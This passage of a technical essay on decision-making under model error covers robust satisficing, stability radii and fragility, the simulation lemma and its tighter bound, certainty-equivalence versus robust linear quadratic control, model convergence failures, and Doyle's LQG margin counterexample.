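The satisficing policies usually reached their targets, and the targets were much closer to the earned returns than the worst-case predictions were. Adding the two columns gives a median return of 54.2 for the nominal policy and both robust policies, and 53.6 and 53.0 for the two satisficing policies. The median returns were therefore nearly the same in this test, and the methods differed mainly in how well they predicted the return.

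One reason may be that a plan need not use all the visits the kernel supplies. A designer could meet a target of 80% by multiplying every x(s, a) in the nominal plan by 0.8. Each action's share of the visits in each state would stay the same, so the policy would still be the nominal one.

Ruan and colleagues also estimated kernels from small samples and chose each method's settings by cross-validation. In most cases, their method had the best average return and the best 10th, 20th and 30th percentiles. In another test, with larger changes to the kernel, robust MDPs with radii of 0.05 and 0.1 had nearly half or more of their returns fall below the prediction, while the satisficing policies remained reliable. The satisficing targets in that test were 80% and 85% of the nominal optimum, so part of the advantage may come from a wider margin.

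### One formula for both criteria

Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025), in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, join the stability radius and fragility through an exponent p ≥ 1. They study a learner that repeatedly chooses an input to an unknown function, while an adversary shifts the input before the function is evaluated. In the notation for policies and models, their formula is

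minimise k over π and k ≥ 0, subject to R(π, P) ≥ τ − [k · d(P, P₀)]ᵖ for every P.

At p = 1, the minimum k is the fragility. When p is very large, the term in brackets is close to zero at distances below 1/k and enormous at distances above it. The constraint then enforces the full target up to a distance of 1/k and has no effect beyond it, so minimising k amounts to maximising the stability radius. Compared with p = 1, intermediate values of p allow smaller losses for small errors and larger losses for large ones.

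For the walker with a target of 7.4, the path has the smaller k when p is below about 4.4, and the ledge does when p is above that. Even p = 2 rules out the earlier mixture of the path and the road at a target of 7, because its return falls below the target in proportion to the error, and any fixed multiple of the squared error is smaller than that shortfall when the error is close enough to zero.

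The learner does not know the function, so it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every input. Saday and colleagues compute k or the radius from the optimistic end of these margins, which encourages the learner to try inputs that may turn out well. If the adversary's shifts never exceed the largest tolerable radius, the version that maximises the radius is guaranteed an average shortfall from the target that shrinks towards zero over time, for standard choices of the statistical model.

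In one experiment, the learner chose insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The patients misjudged the carbohydrates in their meals, typically by about the amount in two slices of bread. A worst-case method did best when its radius matched this error, but both target-based methods outperformed it when its radius was wrong. None of the methods reduced the average shortfall to zero.

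### How much error a given policy tolerates

The stability radius also applies to an existing policy. Kraske and colleagues ask how far a sensor can drift before a fixed policy loses more than a set amount Δ of its value. They work with partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent does not see the state but receives an observation whose probability depends on the state. The target is the policy's nominal value minus Δ, and the distance is the largest change in the probability of any observation. Observations that are impossible in the nominal model stay impossible.

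A larger permitted drift can only lower the worst-case value, so the algorithm needs only a bisection search. It starts at a drift of 0.5, moves up if the policy still meets the target and down if it does not, and halves the interval each time. Each test requires a worst-case evaluation of the policy. If the sensor error may change with the agent's history, the method can handle large problems. One problem, with about 1.5 million states in the chain the method analyses, took half an hour.

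The tolerances differ widely among three standard test problems. In Tiger, the agent listens at two doors to find out which hides a tiger; in Baby, it decides when to feed a crying baby; and in RockSample, a rover looks for valuable rocks.

| Permitted loss of value | Tiger | Baby | RockSample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.141 |
| 25% | 0.015 | 0.141 | 0.706 |
| 85% | 0.047 | 0.498 | 1 |

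In Tiger, a drift of less than five percentage points can reduce the value by 85%. In RockSample, even the worst possible sensor reduces it by only about 35%, so a designer who permits a loss of that size can accept any drift.

Such figures can be used to choose between policies that look equally good in the nominal model. Kraske and colleagues compare two inspection policies for machine parts, one written for a 99% accurate measuring device and one for a device that is about 90% accurate. With the device it was written for, each policy accepts about one in a hundred faulty parts, but the policy for the less accurate device tolerates much more measurement error.

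A single radius sets the same error limit for every sensor, although errors in some sensors do more harm than errors in others. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, show this with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. A constant error of 0.2 in its height reading lowered the average total reward from 3,548 to 2,169, while the same error in its torso angle reading had no harmful effect. They look for the largest set of sensor errors that keeps the loss of average total reward within a given tolerance, with a separate limit for each sensor in each state. An exact solution would require knowing which states the robot visits when its sensors are wrong. They instead use the states it visits when its sensors are correct and add a penalty for large changes in its behaviour. Because this is an approximation, the actual loss can exceed the tolerance.

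### Is it maximin in another form?

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued, in *A Bird's View of Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2010), and elsewhere, that info-gap theory is worst-case optimisation under a new name. One can write the search for the largest stability radius as

max over π and δ of the minimum over P with d(P, P₀) ≤ δ of φ,

where φ equals δ if R(π, P) ≥ τ and −∞ otherwise. This is a maximin problem like Wald's. Ben-Haim replies that his theory does not look for the best worst outcome. It looks for an acceptable outcome under as much uncertainty as possible, and it needs no limit on how wrong the model can be. Worst-case optimisation without such a limit may find that every policy can do arbitrarily badly.

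Sniedovich is right about the mathematics. Suppose a policy π has the largest stability radius, δ, for the target τ. If another policy had a worst-case return above τ within δ, it would still meet the target at a slightly larger radius, and π's radius would not be the largest. So π is also worst-case-optimal at radius δ, unless that radius already covers every model. On the mountain, the ledge has the largest stability radius for targets between 7.33 and 8, the path for targets between 6 and 7.33, and the road for lower targets. Worst-case optimisation selects the same three routes in the same order as its radius grows. Ben-Haim correctly replies that the designer has to supply a target in one case and a radius in the other, but this does not show that the two methods lead to different policies.

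Sniedovich also objects that the stability radius describes only the neighbourhood of the nominal model. Ben-Haim recommends info-gap theory for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be far from the truth, and a policy that tolerates every small error may still fail under a large one, as the snow bridge does. Defenders answer that the estimate is the best one available, so it is useful to know how wrong it can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. This is a good answer when the nominal model is roughly right, but a poor one when nobody has reason to think it is, because the centre of the ball is then arbitrary. Fragility covers distant models too, but it still measures every error from the same estimate.

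### Is the target as arbitrary as the radius?

Raising the target slightly, from 7.3 to 7.4, gives the ledge the largest stability radius instead of the path. Critics can therefore say that the target is as arbitrary as the radius it replaces. Ruan and colleagues reply that a target is more tangible than a radius because it is in the same units as the return. Saday and colleagues add that experts can often supply a target, as clinicians do for blood sugar, but admit that choosing one is hard without such expertise.

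Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, study decisions based on forecasts, such as how much stock to order. They show that if the uncertainty affects only the objective and some convexity conditions hold, targets and radii correspond to each other, and robust satisficing and worst-case optimisation produce the same range of decisions. The fragility is then the rate at which the best worst-case result deteriorates as the radius grows. In the path example, a target of 7.5 has a fragility of 10, and the worst-case value falls by 10 per unit of radius.

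Under these conditions a target is just as arbitrary as the radius it corresponds to. The designer still gains if they know one better than the other, and Zhao and colleagues suggest converting between them to check whether a target implies a sensible level of protection. That check needs evidence about the size of the model error. The mountain club's interval from 100 crossings included values of q up to 0.06 above the estimate. The path is sure to meet a target of 7 only if q is at most 0.05 above the estimate, so the club needs more records before it can promise 7.

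## How much a small model error can cost

The mountain club can calculate directly how much error the path tolerates because a crossing involves only one decision. Over many steps errors can add up, so for longer processes a designer needs a general bound on the total loss. People who see no need for worst-case optimisation use such a bound to argue that a policy optimal for a nearly correct model must be nearly optimal in reality, so the nominal policy is already robust.

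### The simulation lemma

Suppose that the total variation distance between the nominal kernel P₀ and the true kernel P is at most ε for every state and action. Suppose also that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the current state and action. No return can then exceed 1/(1 − γ). The simulation lemma states that the value of any policy differs between the two models by at most

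γε/(1 − γ)².

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002 in work on efficient exploration, according to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

For the proof, fix a policy and write v₀ for its value function in the nominal model and v for the one in the true model. Each satisfies the Bellman equation with the policy's own choice of action in place of the maximum. The current reward is the same in both models and cancels, so

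v₀(s) − v(s) = γ(E₀[v₀(s′)] − E[v(s′)]),

where E₀ and E average over the next state s′ under P₀ and P. Adding and subtracting E[v₀(s′)] gives

v₀(s) − v(s) = γ(E₀[v₀(s′)] − E[v₀(s′)]) + γE[v₀(s′) − v(s′)].

The first term compares the averages of v₀ under two distributions that are at most ε apart. At worst, a probability of ε moves from the most valuable state to the least valuable one. Their values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the term is at most γε/(1 − γ). The second term is at most γD, where D is the largest difference between v₀ and v in any state. The same limits hold with the signs reversed. Therefore D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

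The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a single wrong transition can lower all later rewards, and the agent risks a wrong transition at every step. If the reward also depends on the next state, as in the mountain example, the same argument gives the slightly larger bound ε/(1 − γ)².

### A chain that can fall

A two-state chain shows how tight the lemma's bound is. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step and the second gives 0. In the nominal model, the chain always stays in the first state, so that state's value is 1/(1 − γ). In the true model, the chain moves to the second state with probability ε at each step and never returns, which lowers the value to 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). At γ = 0.99, the nominal value is 100, and the true values are as follows.

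| Error ε | True value | Loss | Simulation lemma's bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 83.2 | 495 |

The lemma's bound on the loss is nearly exact for the smallest errors. At ε = 0.01 the bound is twice the actual loss, and at ε = 0.05 it is almost five times the entire return.

Lobel and Parr explain why the lemma's bound is too large. Its proof adds a new error of ε at every step, so after 200 steps at ε = 0.01 the total misplaced probability is 2, more than the maximum possible of 1. They instead track the overlap between the two models' distributions over states, which retains at least a fraction 1 − ε of its value at each step.

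One can picture this as two runs of the same policy, one in each model, that share their random numbers. At each step the runs separate with probability at most ε, so they are still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. After 200 steps at ε = 0.01, the chance that they have separated is at most 0.87. Once they have separated, the true run can fall behind by at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted losses gives the bound of Lobel and Parr,

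1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The bound equals the loss in the two-state chain, so improving it requires further assumptions. For small ε, it reduces to the simulation lemma.

The chain loses a fraction γε/(1 − γ + γε) of its value, so whether an error counts as small depends on how ε compares with 1 − γ. An error of 0.001 reduces the value by 0.9% at γ = 0.9, 9% at γ = 0.99 and 50% at γ = 0.999. A per-step error that has little effect over ten steps can therefore ruin a policy that has to run for a thousand.

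### From lost value to regret

The agent in this chain has no choice of action, so its regret is zero however far its value falls. To bound regret in general, let π₀ be the nominal policy and π* the best policy for the true model. Then

R(π*, P) − R(π₀, P) = [R(π*, P) − R(π*, P₀)] + [R(π*, P₀) − R(π₀, P₀)] + [R(π₀, P₀) − R(π₀, P)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π₀ is optimal for P₀. Each of the other two brackets is the difference between one policy's returns in the two models, so the simulation lemma bounds it. The nominal policy's regret is therefore at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². Lobel and Parr's tighter bound can replace the simulation lemma's, in which case the regret is at most twice their bound.

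The factor of 2 covers the case where the model overestimates the value of the chosen policy and underestimates the value of the best one. Often the two errors have the same sign. If the mountain is icier than expected, for example, the model overestimates the value of both the ledge and the path.

In an unlucky case the regret comes close to the limit. Suppose an owner has to commit to one of two machines, each of which pays 1 per step until it fails. In the model both fail with probability 0.001 per step, so at γ = 0.99 both are worth 91, and the owner tosses a coin to choose. In reality the chosen machine fails with probability 0.002 per step and the other never fails. The owner's return is 83.5, while the other machine would have returned 100. The regret is therefore 16.5, compared with a limit of 18.0 from the tighter bound, and the two figures get closer as the errors shrink. So the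 nominal policy's regret can grow in proportion to ε, at a rate of about 2γ/(1 − γ)².

Kara and Yüksel prove a similar bound for a much broader class of problems, including those with continuous states or noisy observations. With total variation measured on a scale from 0 to 1, their limit on the nominal policy's excess cost is 4cγε/(1 − γ)², where c is the largest absolute cost of a single step. When costs lie between 0 and 1, this is twice the limit above. Subtracting ½ from every cost makes the two limits agree, because it reduces c to ½ and changes every policy's total cost by the same amount. Their bound on the error in the designer's estimate of the best achievable cost is half as large as their limit on excess cost.

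Both results require the model to be accurate in total variation, uniformly over all states and actions. Under weaker conditions, the loss may not shrink to zero as the model improves.

### Errors that matter and errors that do not

Total variation treats all misplaced probability alike. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook on machine learning, give a bound that depends on what the error does to the agent's prospects. For each state and action, take the expected optimal value of the next state under the true kernel and under the nominal one, and let Δ be the largest difference between the two. The nominal policy's regret is then at most

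2γΔ/(1 − γ)².

Suppose a navigation model predicts that a driver will leave a roundabout in the left lane, but the driver always leaves in the right lane, and both lanes are equally good from there on. The total variation distance is 1, so the simulation lemma gives no useful bound, even though Δ and the regret are both 0.

When the error affects the values, this bound can be much looser than the simulation lemma's. In the two-machine example, Δ is 0.1 and the bound is 1,980, although no return can exceed 100.

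Hardt and Recht use their bound to calculate how much data a designer needs. With N observations spread evenly over S states and A actions, the regret is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

[2γ/(1 − γ)³] · √(SA ln(2SA/δ)/N).

For 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, a designer would need about 42 million observations of each action in each state to be 95% sure that the regret is below 1. A more careful proof replaces (1 − γ)³ with (1 − γ)^1.5, which would reduce this number to about 42,000 if the constants stayed the same.

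These numbers are large, but the refined bound's scaling with S, A, N and 1/(1 − γ) cannot be improved. In general, a method that corrects for model error cannot find a near-optimal policy from substantially less data than one that ignores it. This is a strong argument for using the nominal policy when the error comes from limited data, but not when it comes from a simulator with the wrong physics.

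### Linear systems with quadratic costs

In the example with two machines, a slight error tips the choice from one machine to the other. Many control problems have no such jumps, because the action is a quantity such as a voltage or a thrust, which the designer can adjust gradually. The standard case is the linear quadratic regulator, in which the state x and the control u are vectors and

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

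where A and B are matrices and w is random noise. The cost at each step is a quadratic function of x and u, and the designer minimises its long-run average. For a drone, x could be its deviation from level flight and u the correcting thrust. When A and B are known, the best policy is a fixed linear rule, u = Kx, and a matrix equation called the Riccati equation gives K.

In control engineering, certainty equivalence means estimating A and B from data and then designing the controller as if the estimates were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) prove in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that if the errors in A and B are each at most ε, and ε is small enough, the resulting nominal controller's cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most a constant times ε². Each error is measured by the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector.

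Hardt and Recht briefly explain why the extra cost grows with the square of the model error. Let J(K) be the true cost of the rule K, and let K* be the best rule. A small model error ε leads to a rule that differs from K* by at most a constant multiple of ε. The cost has its minimum at K*, so its slope there is zero, and a small step away from K* raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the step. The argument works whenever the best rule varies smoothly with the model and the cost is twice differentiable. It fails for the two machines because the best choice jumps from one to the other.

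In an example with a single state variable, the true dynamics are xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, where the noise wₜ has variance 1 and the cost per step is x² + u². The best rule is u = −0.618x, with an average cost of 1.618 per step. The designer knows everything except the coefficient a of xₜ, whose true value is 1.

| Assumed a | Cost the designer expects | Actual cost | Excess over the best cost |
|---|---|---|---|
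| 0.8 | 1.370 | 1.707 | 0.089 |
| 0.9 | 1.484 | 1.640 | 0.022 |
| 1.0 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.774 | 1.639 | 0.021 |
| 1.2 | 1.952 | 1.702 | 0.084 |

Doubling the error multiplies the excess by about four. An error of 10% in a raises the cost by only 1.3%.

The designer's estimate of the cost is much less accurate. A designer who assumes 0.9 expects a cost of 1.484 but gets 1.640, a degradation of 0.156. At 0.8, the degradation is 0.337. Degradation grows in proportion to the error while regret grows with its square, so the nominal controller is much more robust when judged by regret than by degradation.

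The square law also holds only when the assumed value of a is close to the true one. A designer who assumes a = 0.2 has an actual cost of 5.3. One who assumes a = 0 expects the state to go to zero by itself, and so applies no control. The true state then wanders further and further from zero, and the average cost is infinite.

### The comparison with robust synthesis

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, developed a method that guards against this failure:

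1. Run experiments with random controls and estimate A and B by least squares.
2. Find limits on the errors in both estimates, from theory or by resampling.
3. Compute a controller that keeps the cost low for every system within those limits.

Finding the exact worst-case optimum in step 3 is computationally intractable, so the method minimises an upper bound on the worst-case cost instead. This bound is the cost in the estimated model divided by 1 − H, where H limits how strongly the controlled system can amplify the model errors. If H is below 1, the controller is certain to stabilise the true system, meaning that the state does not grow without limit.

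Dean and colleagues prove that the excess cost of their robust controller is at most proportional to ε, compared with ε² for the nominal controller. The estimation error ε shrinks like 1/√N with N experiments, so a hundredfold increase in data divides the nominal controller's bound by 100 but the robust controller's by only 10.

Whether the excess is proportional to the model error or to its square matters even more for a controller that keeps learning while it runs. Such a controller adds random noise to its actions to improve its estimates. Noise of variance σ² over T steps reduces the estimation error to about 1/(σ√T), but adds about Tσ² to the total excess. If the excess per step is proportional to the error, the total is about √T/σ + Tσ², which is of order T^(2/3) for the best choice of σ. If it is proportional to the squared error, the total is about 1/σ² + Tσ², which is of order √T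 for the best choice of σ. Mania and colleagues note that this is nearly the lowest order that any method can achieve.

However, the guarantee for the nominal controller covers much smaller errors. In the example with one state variable, the general theorem of Mania and colleagues applies only if the error in a is below about 0.0006. The theorem of Dean and colleagues applies up to about 0.12, but at an error of 0.1 its bound on the cost is at least 80% above the best cost. Neither theorem closely describes the results in the table, where the nominal controller follows the square law up to an error of 0.2. Both theorems give upper bounds whose constants reflect the method of proof.

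For the same reason, a bound proportional to ε does not show that a robust controller's excess cost is proportional to ε. Suppose the designer estimates a as 1.1 and knows that the error is at most 0.1. The exact worst-case-optimal controller is designed for a = 1.2. If a is really 1, this controller has a cost of 1.702, and the nominal controller has a cost of 1.639. If a is really 1.2, the costs are 1.952 and 1.984 respectively. At a = 1, the worst-case-optimal controller's excess cost is four times the nominal controller's, but it also follows the square law, because the model the controller is designed for differs from the true one by at most twice the error bound.

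Simulations by Dean and colleagues give better evidence that nominal controllers tolerate less error than robust ones. Their system has three weakly linked state variables, each of which grows by about 1% per step without control, and the cost function penalises state deviations much less than control. When the nominal controller stabilised the system, it often had a lower cost than the robust controllers. But even after 60 experiments of six steps each, it stabilised the system in only about 80 of 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

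A calculation for just one of the three variables suggests why. With a = 1.01 and a weight of only 0.001 on x², the best rule is u = −0.042x, which is barely enough to keep the state from growing. A designer who estimates a as 0.95 expects the state to shrink by itself and uses u = −0.009x. The true state then grows by about 0.1% per step, without limit. A designer who has the same estimate but optimises for the worst case within a radius of 0.06 plans for a = 1.01 and gets exactly the best rule.

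Dean and colleagues also tried a version of their method that enforces stability but otherwise barely penalises uncertainty. The full method's excess cost was nearly ten times as high. Mania and colleagues explain that when the estimates are good, the stability constraint has no effect and this version returns the nominal controller.

Zheng, Furieri and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems*, find the same pattern when the controller receives only noisy measurements of part of the state. For systems that are stable without control, the excess cost of their robust controller is at most proportional to ε. The nominal controller has a bound proportional to ε², but it isn't guaranteed to keep the system stable when the model is wrong. They call this a trade-off between optimality and robustness. An unstable system has infinite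 cost, so a worst-case objective requires the controller to stabilise every system in the set, whereas the nominal objective only requires it to stabilise the nominal model.

### Is the nominal policy robust enough?

In a finite MDP, the nominal policy's regret goes to zero with the total variation error, without any extra calculation to make the policy robust. The simulation lemma also gives no reason to prefer the worst-case-optimal policy, because the regret bound is 2B for both policies, where B is the lemma's limit on the change in value. To derive the bound for the worst-case-optimal policy, let the uncertainty set contain every kernel within ε of P₀. In the true model, this policy's return is at least its worst-case return. That is no lower than the nominal policy's worst-case return, which is at least R*(P₀) − B. The best return in the true model is at most R*(P₀) + B, so the worst-case-optimal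 policy's regret is at most 2B.

But this limit is small only for very accurate models. At γ = 0.99, ε must be at most 0.00005 to guarantee that the regret stays below 1% of the maximum return. With 10,000 crossings, the mountain club had a margin of about 0.004 on the chance of a slip, and it would need roughly 70 million crossings to reach 0.00005. A designer with a realistic amount of data and a long task cannot rely on the general bound. The actual regret may well be far smaller, as it is for the ledge, but the designer has to examine the particular problem to find out.

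In linear quadratic control, the main thing to check is stability, and a designer can check it without giving up the nominal controller. Dean and colleagues point out that their stability condition applies to any controller, including the nominal one. With one state variable and an error only in a, the condition is that the error must be smaller than 1 minus the factor that multiplies the controlled state at each step in the model. For the designer who assumed a = 1.1, this factor is 0.40, so the nominal controller is stable for errors below 0.60. For the designer who estimated 0.95 instead of 1.01, the factor is 0.941, so the condition holds only for errors below 0.059, just under the actual error of 0.06. A designer who knows only that the error is at most 0.06 would therefore see that the nominal controller might be unstable, and could switch to a robust one.

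## Cases in which a small model error causes a large loss

The nominal policy's guarantees depend on other assumptions besides stability. The simulation lemma requires a model that is accurate in total variation and a return that discounts later rewards. The square law for linear systems requires a controller that observes the full state. If one of these assumptions fails, a very small model error can cause a large loss.

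### Ways in which models can converge

Suppose that a designer's models get closer and closer to the true one. For a given state and action, the distributions over the next state can converge in three senses, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- **Weak convergence** means that the expected value of every bounded continuous function of the next state converges.
- **Setwise convergence** means that the probability of every fixed event converges.
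- **Total variation convergence** means that the largest error over all events goes to zero.

The cart in the earlier example always stops at one point on a track. Suppose the n-th model places that point 1/n millimetres from its true position. When n is large, a continuous function of the position has nearly the same value at the true and modelled stopping points, so the models converge weakly. But the cart stops exactly at the true point with probability 1 in reality and 0 in every model, so the models do not converge setwise, and the total variation distance stays at 1.

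Setwise convergence can also leave a large error in total variation. Suppose the true position is uniform between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 2n equal strips. The n-th model spreads all the probability evenly over the odd-numbered strips. As n grows, the model's probability for any fixed event, such as a position below 0.3, approaches the true value. But the event "the position is in an odd-numbered strip" changes with n, and it always has probability 1 in the model and ½ in reality, so the total variation distance stays at ½.

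When there are finitely many states, the three senses of convergence coincide. With continuous states, many realistic models converge only weakly. Kara and Yüksel give the example of a designer who knows the distribution of the disturbances but has a slightly wrong function for the dynamics. Similarly, a model built directly from n recorded disturbances puts all its probability on n points, so its total variation distance from any continuous distribution is 1, however large n is. If the disturbances have a probability density, the designer can instead use a smoothed estimate that converges in total variation.

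### Wrong predictions

In the earlier example of a controller that guesses the position of an unseen object, the models converge only weakly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the predicted cost is near 0.9 instead of 9. This happens because the true object keeps jumping if it is at exactly 1 or −1, but from any nearby point it moves to 0 and stays there, so a tiny displacement changes its whole later path. The nominal policy is still optimal, so the example shows only that the computed cost can be wrong.

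The same is true when the controller sees the object but must guess either 1 or −1. The predicted cost then approaches 8.1 while the true cost is 0, but guessing whichever value is nearer to the object is optimal in both models.

Another of Kara and Yüksel's examples shows how optimisation can select the actions about which the model is most wrong. The controller chooses a number u from 0 to 1. In the n-th model, the next state is uniform between uⁿ and 1 + uⁿ. In reality, it is uniform between 0 and 1 for every u below 1. For any fixed u below 1, uⁿ goes to zero as n grows, and so does the total variation error. But the cost is lowest for states between about 0.37 and 1.37, so the designer chooses the u for which uⁿ is 0.37. That u is 0.905 for n = 10 and 0.990 for n = 100, and the error at the chosen action is 0.37 for every n. The designer expects a cost of 1.10 per step, but the actual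 cost is 1.42.

Kara and Yüksel treat this example as a failure of robustness as well as of cost prediction, although no action does better in reality than the one the designer chose. The policy would also fail if the example were changed slightly to include a safe action that costs 1.2 per step. The designer would reject the safe action for one expected to cost 1.10 that actually costs 1.42. The simulation lemma rules this out because it limits the largest error over all actions.

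### Policies that fail in states the model never reaches

In other examples by Kara and Yüksel, the policy itself fails. In one, the state is a position between 0 and 2 and starts at 0. In reality, every action leads to position 1. In the n-th model, the controller can move to 1 − 1/n and stay there. Two of the three actions carry no penalty at positions up to 1, and the third always carries a penalty of 3.

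One policy takes the high-cost action only at positions strictly between 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n. In the model, the system never reaches those positions from 0, so the policy has zero cost and is optimal. In reality, the system is at position 1 from the second step on and incurs a cost of 3 at each of those steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost is 27, although a cost of zero was possible. This happens for every n, even though the costs are continuous and the models converge weakly to the truth.

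Kara and Yüksel use the strips to construct a similar failure under setwise convergence. In the n-th model, the controller can keep the state in the odd-numbered strips forever, so its actions in the even-numbered strips do not matter. In the true system, the state lands in an even-numbered strip half the time. If the policy takes a high-cost action there, its expected cost per step approaches 1.25, compared with 0.5 for the best policy.

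Both policies are optimal from the designer's starting state but not from every state. At position 1, the expensive action is a mistake even in the model. Value iteration avoids such mistakes because it computes an optimal action for every state. An agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator can still make them, because it gets no experience of states the simulator never reaches.

### Conditions that restore robustness

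Besides their bound for uniform errors in total variation, Kara and Yüksel prove robustness under weaker forms of convergence, with extra conditions.

Total variation convergence for each state is enough if it also holds when the action varies slightly from model to model. The true kernel and the costs must then be continuous in the action, and the set of actions must be compact (closed and bounded, for sets of numbers or vectors). This rules out the example with uⁿ, where the true next state jumps as u reaches 1.

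Weak convergence is enough under four conditions: it holds even when the state and action vary slightly, the kernels and costs are continuous in both, the set of actions is compact, and each nominal policy is optimal from every starting state. Instead of requiring the last condition, the designer can consider only policies that share a limit on how abruptly they change with the state. The earlier example of the cart that drove off the table violates the continuity condition because its reward drops suddenly at the edge.

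Sensor noise can also replace the requirement that the policy be optimal from every starting state, if it makes the distribution of observations change continuously, in total variation, as the state changes. Adding Gaussian noise to a position reading meets this condition. A controller with such a sensor cannot reliably tell position 1 from position 1 − 1/n, so it cannot take the high-loss action at one and avoid it at the other.

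### Long-run average reward

People who run a process indefinitely often maximise the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. For the earlier two-state chain, which earns 1 per step until it leaves the first state for good, the average is 1 under the nominal model. If the true probability of leaving is any ε above 0, even one in a million, the chain eventually leaves and its average reward is 0. With discounting, the loss would go to zero as ε does.

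This loss becomes regret if the owner could instead choose a safe process with a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The nominal policy chooses the chain and gets an average reward of 0, so its regret is 0.5 per step however small ε is. An owner who makes the opposite error, assuming a tiny risk of failure that does not exist, chooses the safe process and also gives up 0.5 per step. The example has only a few states and a total variation error of ε, so neither a finite state space nor a small total variation error prevents this loss.

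A way back from the second state can keep the loss small. If the chain returns with probability ρ per step, its average reward is ρ/(ρ + ε), which is 0.99 when ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. But the error ε has to be small compared with ρ. At ρ = 0.001, the same error halves the average reward.

*Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel, 2020) shows that conditions sufficient for accurate predictions of discounted cost are not sufficient for average cost. In its example, the true state starts at 0 and never moves, while in the n-th model it drifts by 1/n per step. The cost at each step is the state's distance from 0, up to a maximum of 1. As n grows, the drift over any fixed number of steps becomes negligible, but in every model the state eventually passes 1, so the predicted average cost is always 1, while the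 true average cost is 0.

A condition called uniform ergodicity excludes cases in which a small model error causes a large loss. Under every stationary policy, the distribution of the state must settle into a long-run distribution that does not depend on the starting state, and it must do so at some minimum speed common to all the policies and models. An error then has only temporary effects, because the process returns to its usual behaviour.

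Under this condition and suitable continuity conditions, Kara and colleagues prove that the nominal policy's average cost approaches the optimum. If the models converge in total variation, the result holds for any stationary nominal policy. Under weak convergence, the policy must also solve the average-cost version of the Bellman equation in every state. Otherwise the earlier problem with unvisited states recurs. In one of their examples, a policy's cost per step is almost zero in the model and 3 in reality.

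With finitely many states and actions, it is enough that, for each stationary policy, the process ends up in the same group of states wherever it starts. The nominal two-state chain violates this condition because it never leaves its starting state.

Uniform ergodicity also limits the harm from early mistakes. Kara and colleagues consider a designer who keeps re-estimating the model and switches to the new nominal policy at intervals, each much longer than all the earlier ones combined. If the estimates converge to the truth in one of the senses above, the initial error does not affect the long-run average cost.

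The results also cover linear quadratic control with Gaussian noise when the controller sees the whole state and can influence every part of it. As the estimates of the matrices A and B improve, the nominal controller's average cost approaches the optimum, and the gap shrinks with the square of the estimation error.

### Control from noisy measurements

In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, the controller instead receives noisy measurements of part of the state. The optimal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which predicts the state from the model and corrects the prediction with each measurement. It then applies the linear rule that would be optimal if it received the exact state, using the estimate in place of the state.

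Engineers use stability margins to describe how much error such a loop tolerates. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the control's real effect can differ from its modelled effect before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is the delay the loop tolerates, measured as an angle within one cycle of an oscillation. If the controller observes the whole state and acts continuously, the optimal controller always has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. It also stays stable if the control's real effect is half the modelled effect or anything greater.

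*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) proved that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins, using an example with two state variables, one control and one measurement. Without control, both variables grow, and the control acts on the measured variable only through the other one.

The optimal rule in this example multiplies the sum of the two estimated variables by −f, and the filter corrects each estimate by d times the error in the predicted measurement. Here

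f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ),

where q is the penalty on the state relative to the control, and σ is the variance of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. The system becomes unstable if the control is stronger than the model assumes by a factor of 1 + 1/(fd) or more. For q = σ = 1, the limit is an excess of about 5.6%. For q = σ = 1,000, it is about 0.09%, and it approaches zero as either number grows. The controller is optimal for the nominal model in every case.

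Instability makes the average cost, and therefore the loss, infinite. But each of these controllers tolerates some model error, and a sufficiently accurate model still leads to a nearly optimal cost. Doyle's example shows that the model may have to be accurate to within a fraction of one per cent or less, and that optimality alone guarantees no fixed margin for error.

### Reinforcement learning on Doyle's example

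In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether a learned policy would be equally fragile. They used Doyle's system with q = σ = 1,000 and a time step of 0.1 seconds. Their policy had four adjustable numbers and no built-in knowledge of the dynamics. They started from 30,000 random settings and improved each with 100 gradient steps.

| Controller | Average cost | Tolerated factor on the control | Phase margin |
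|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best policy found by the search | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.33° |

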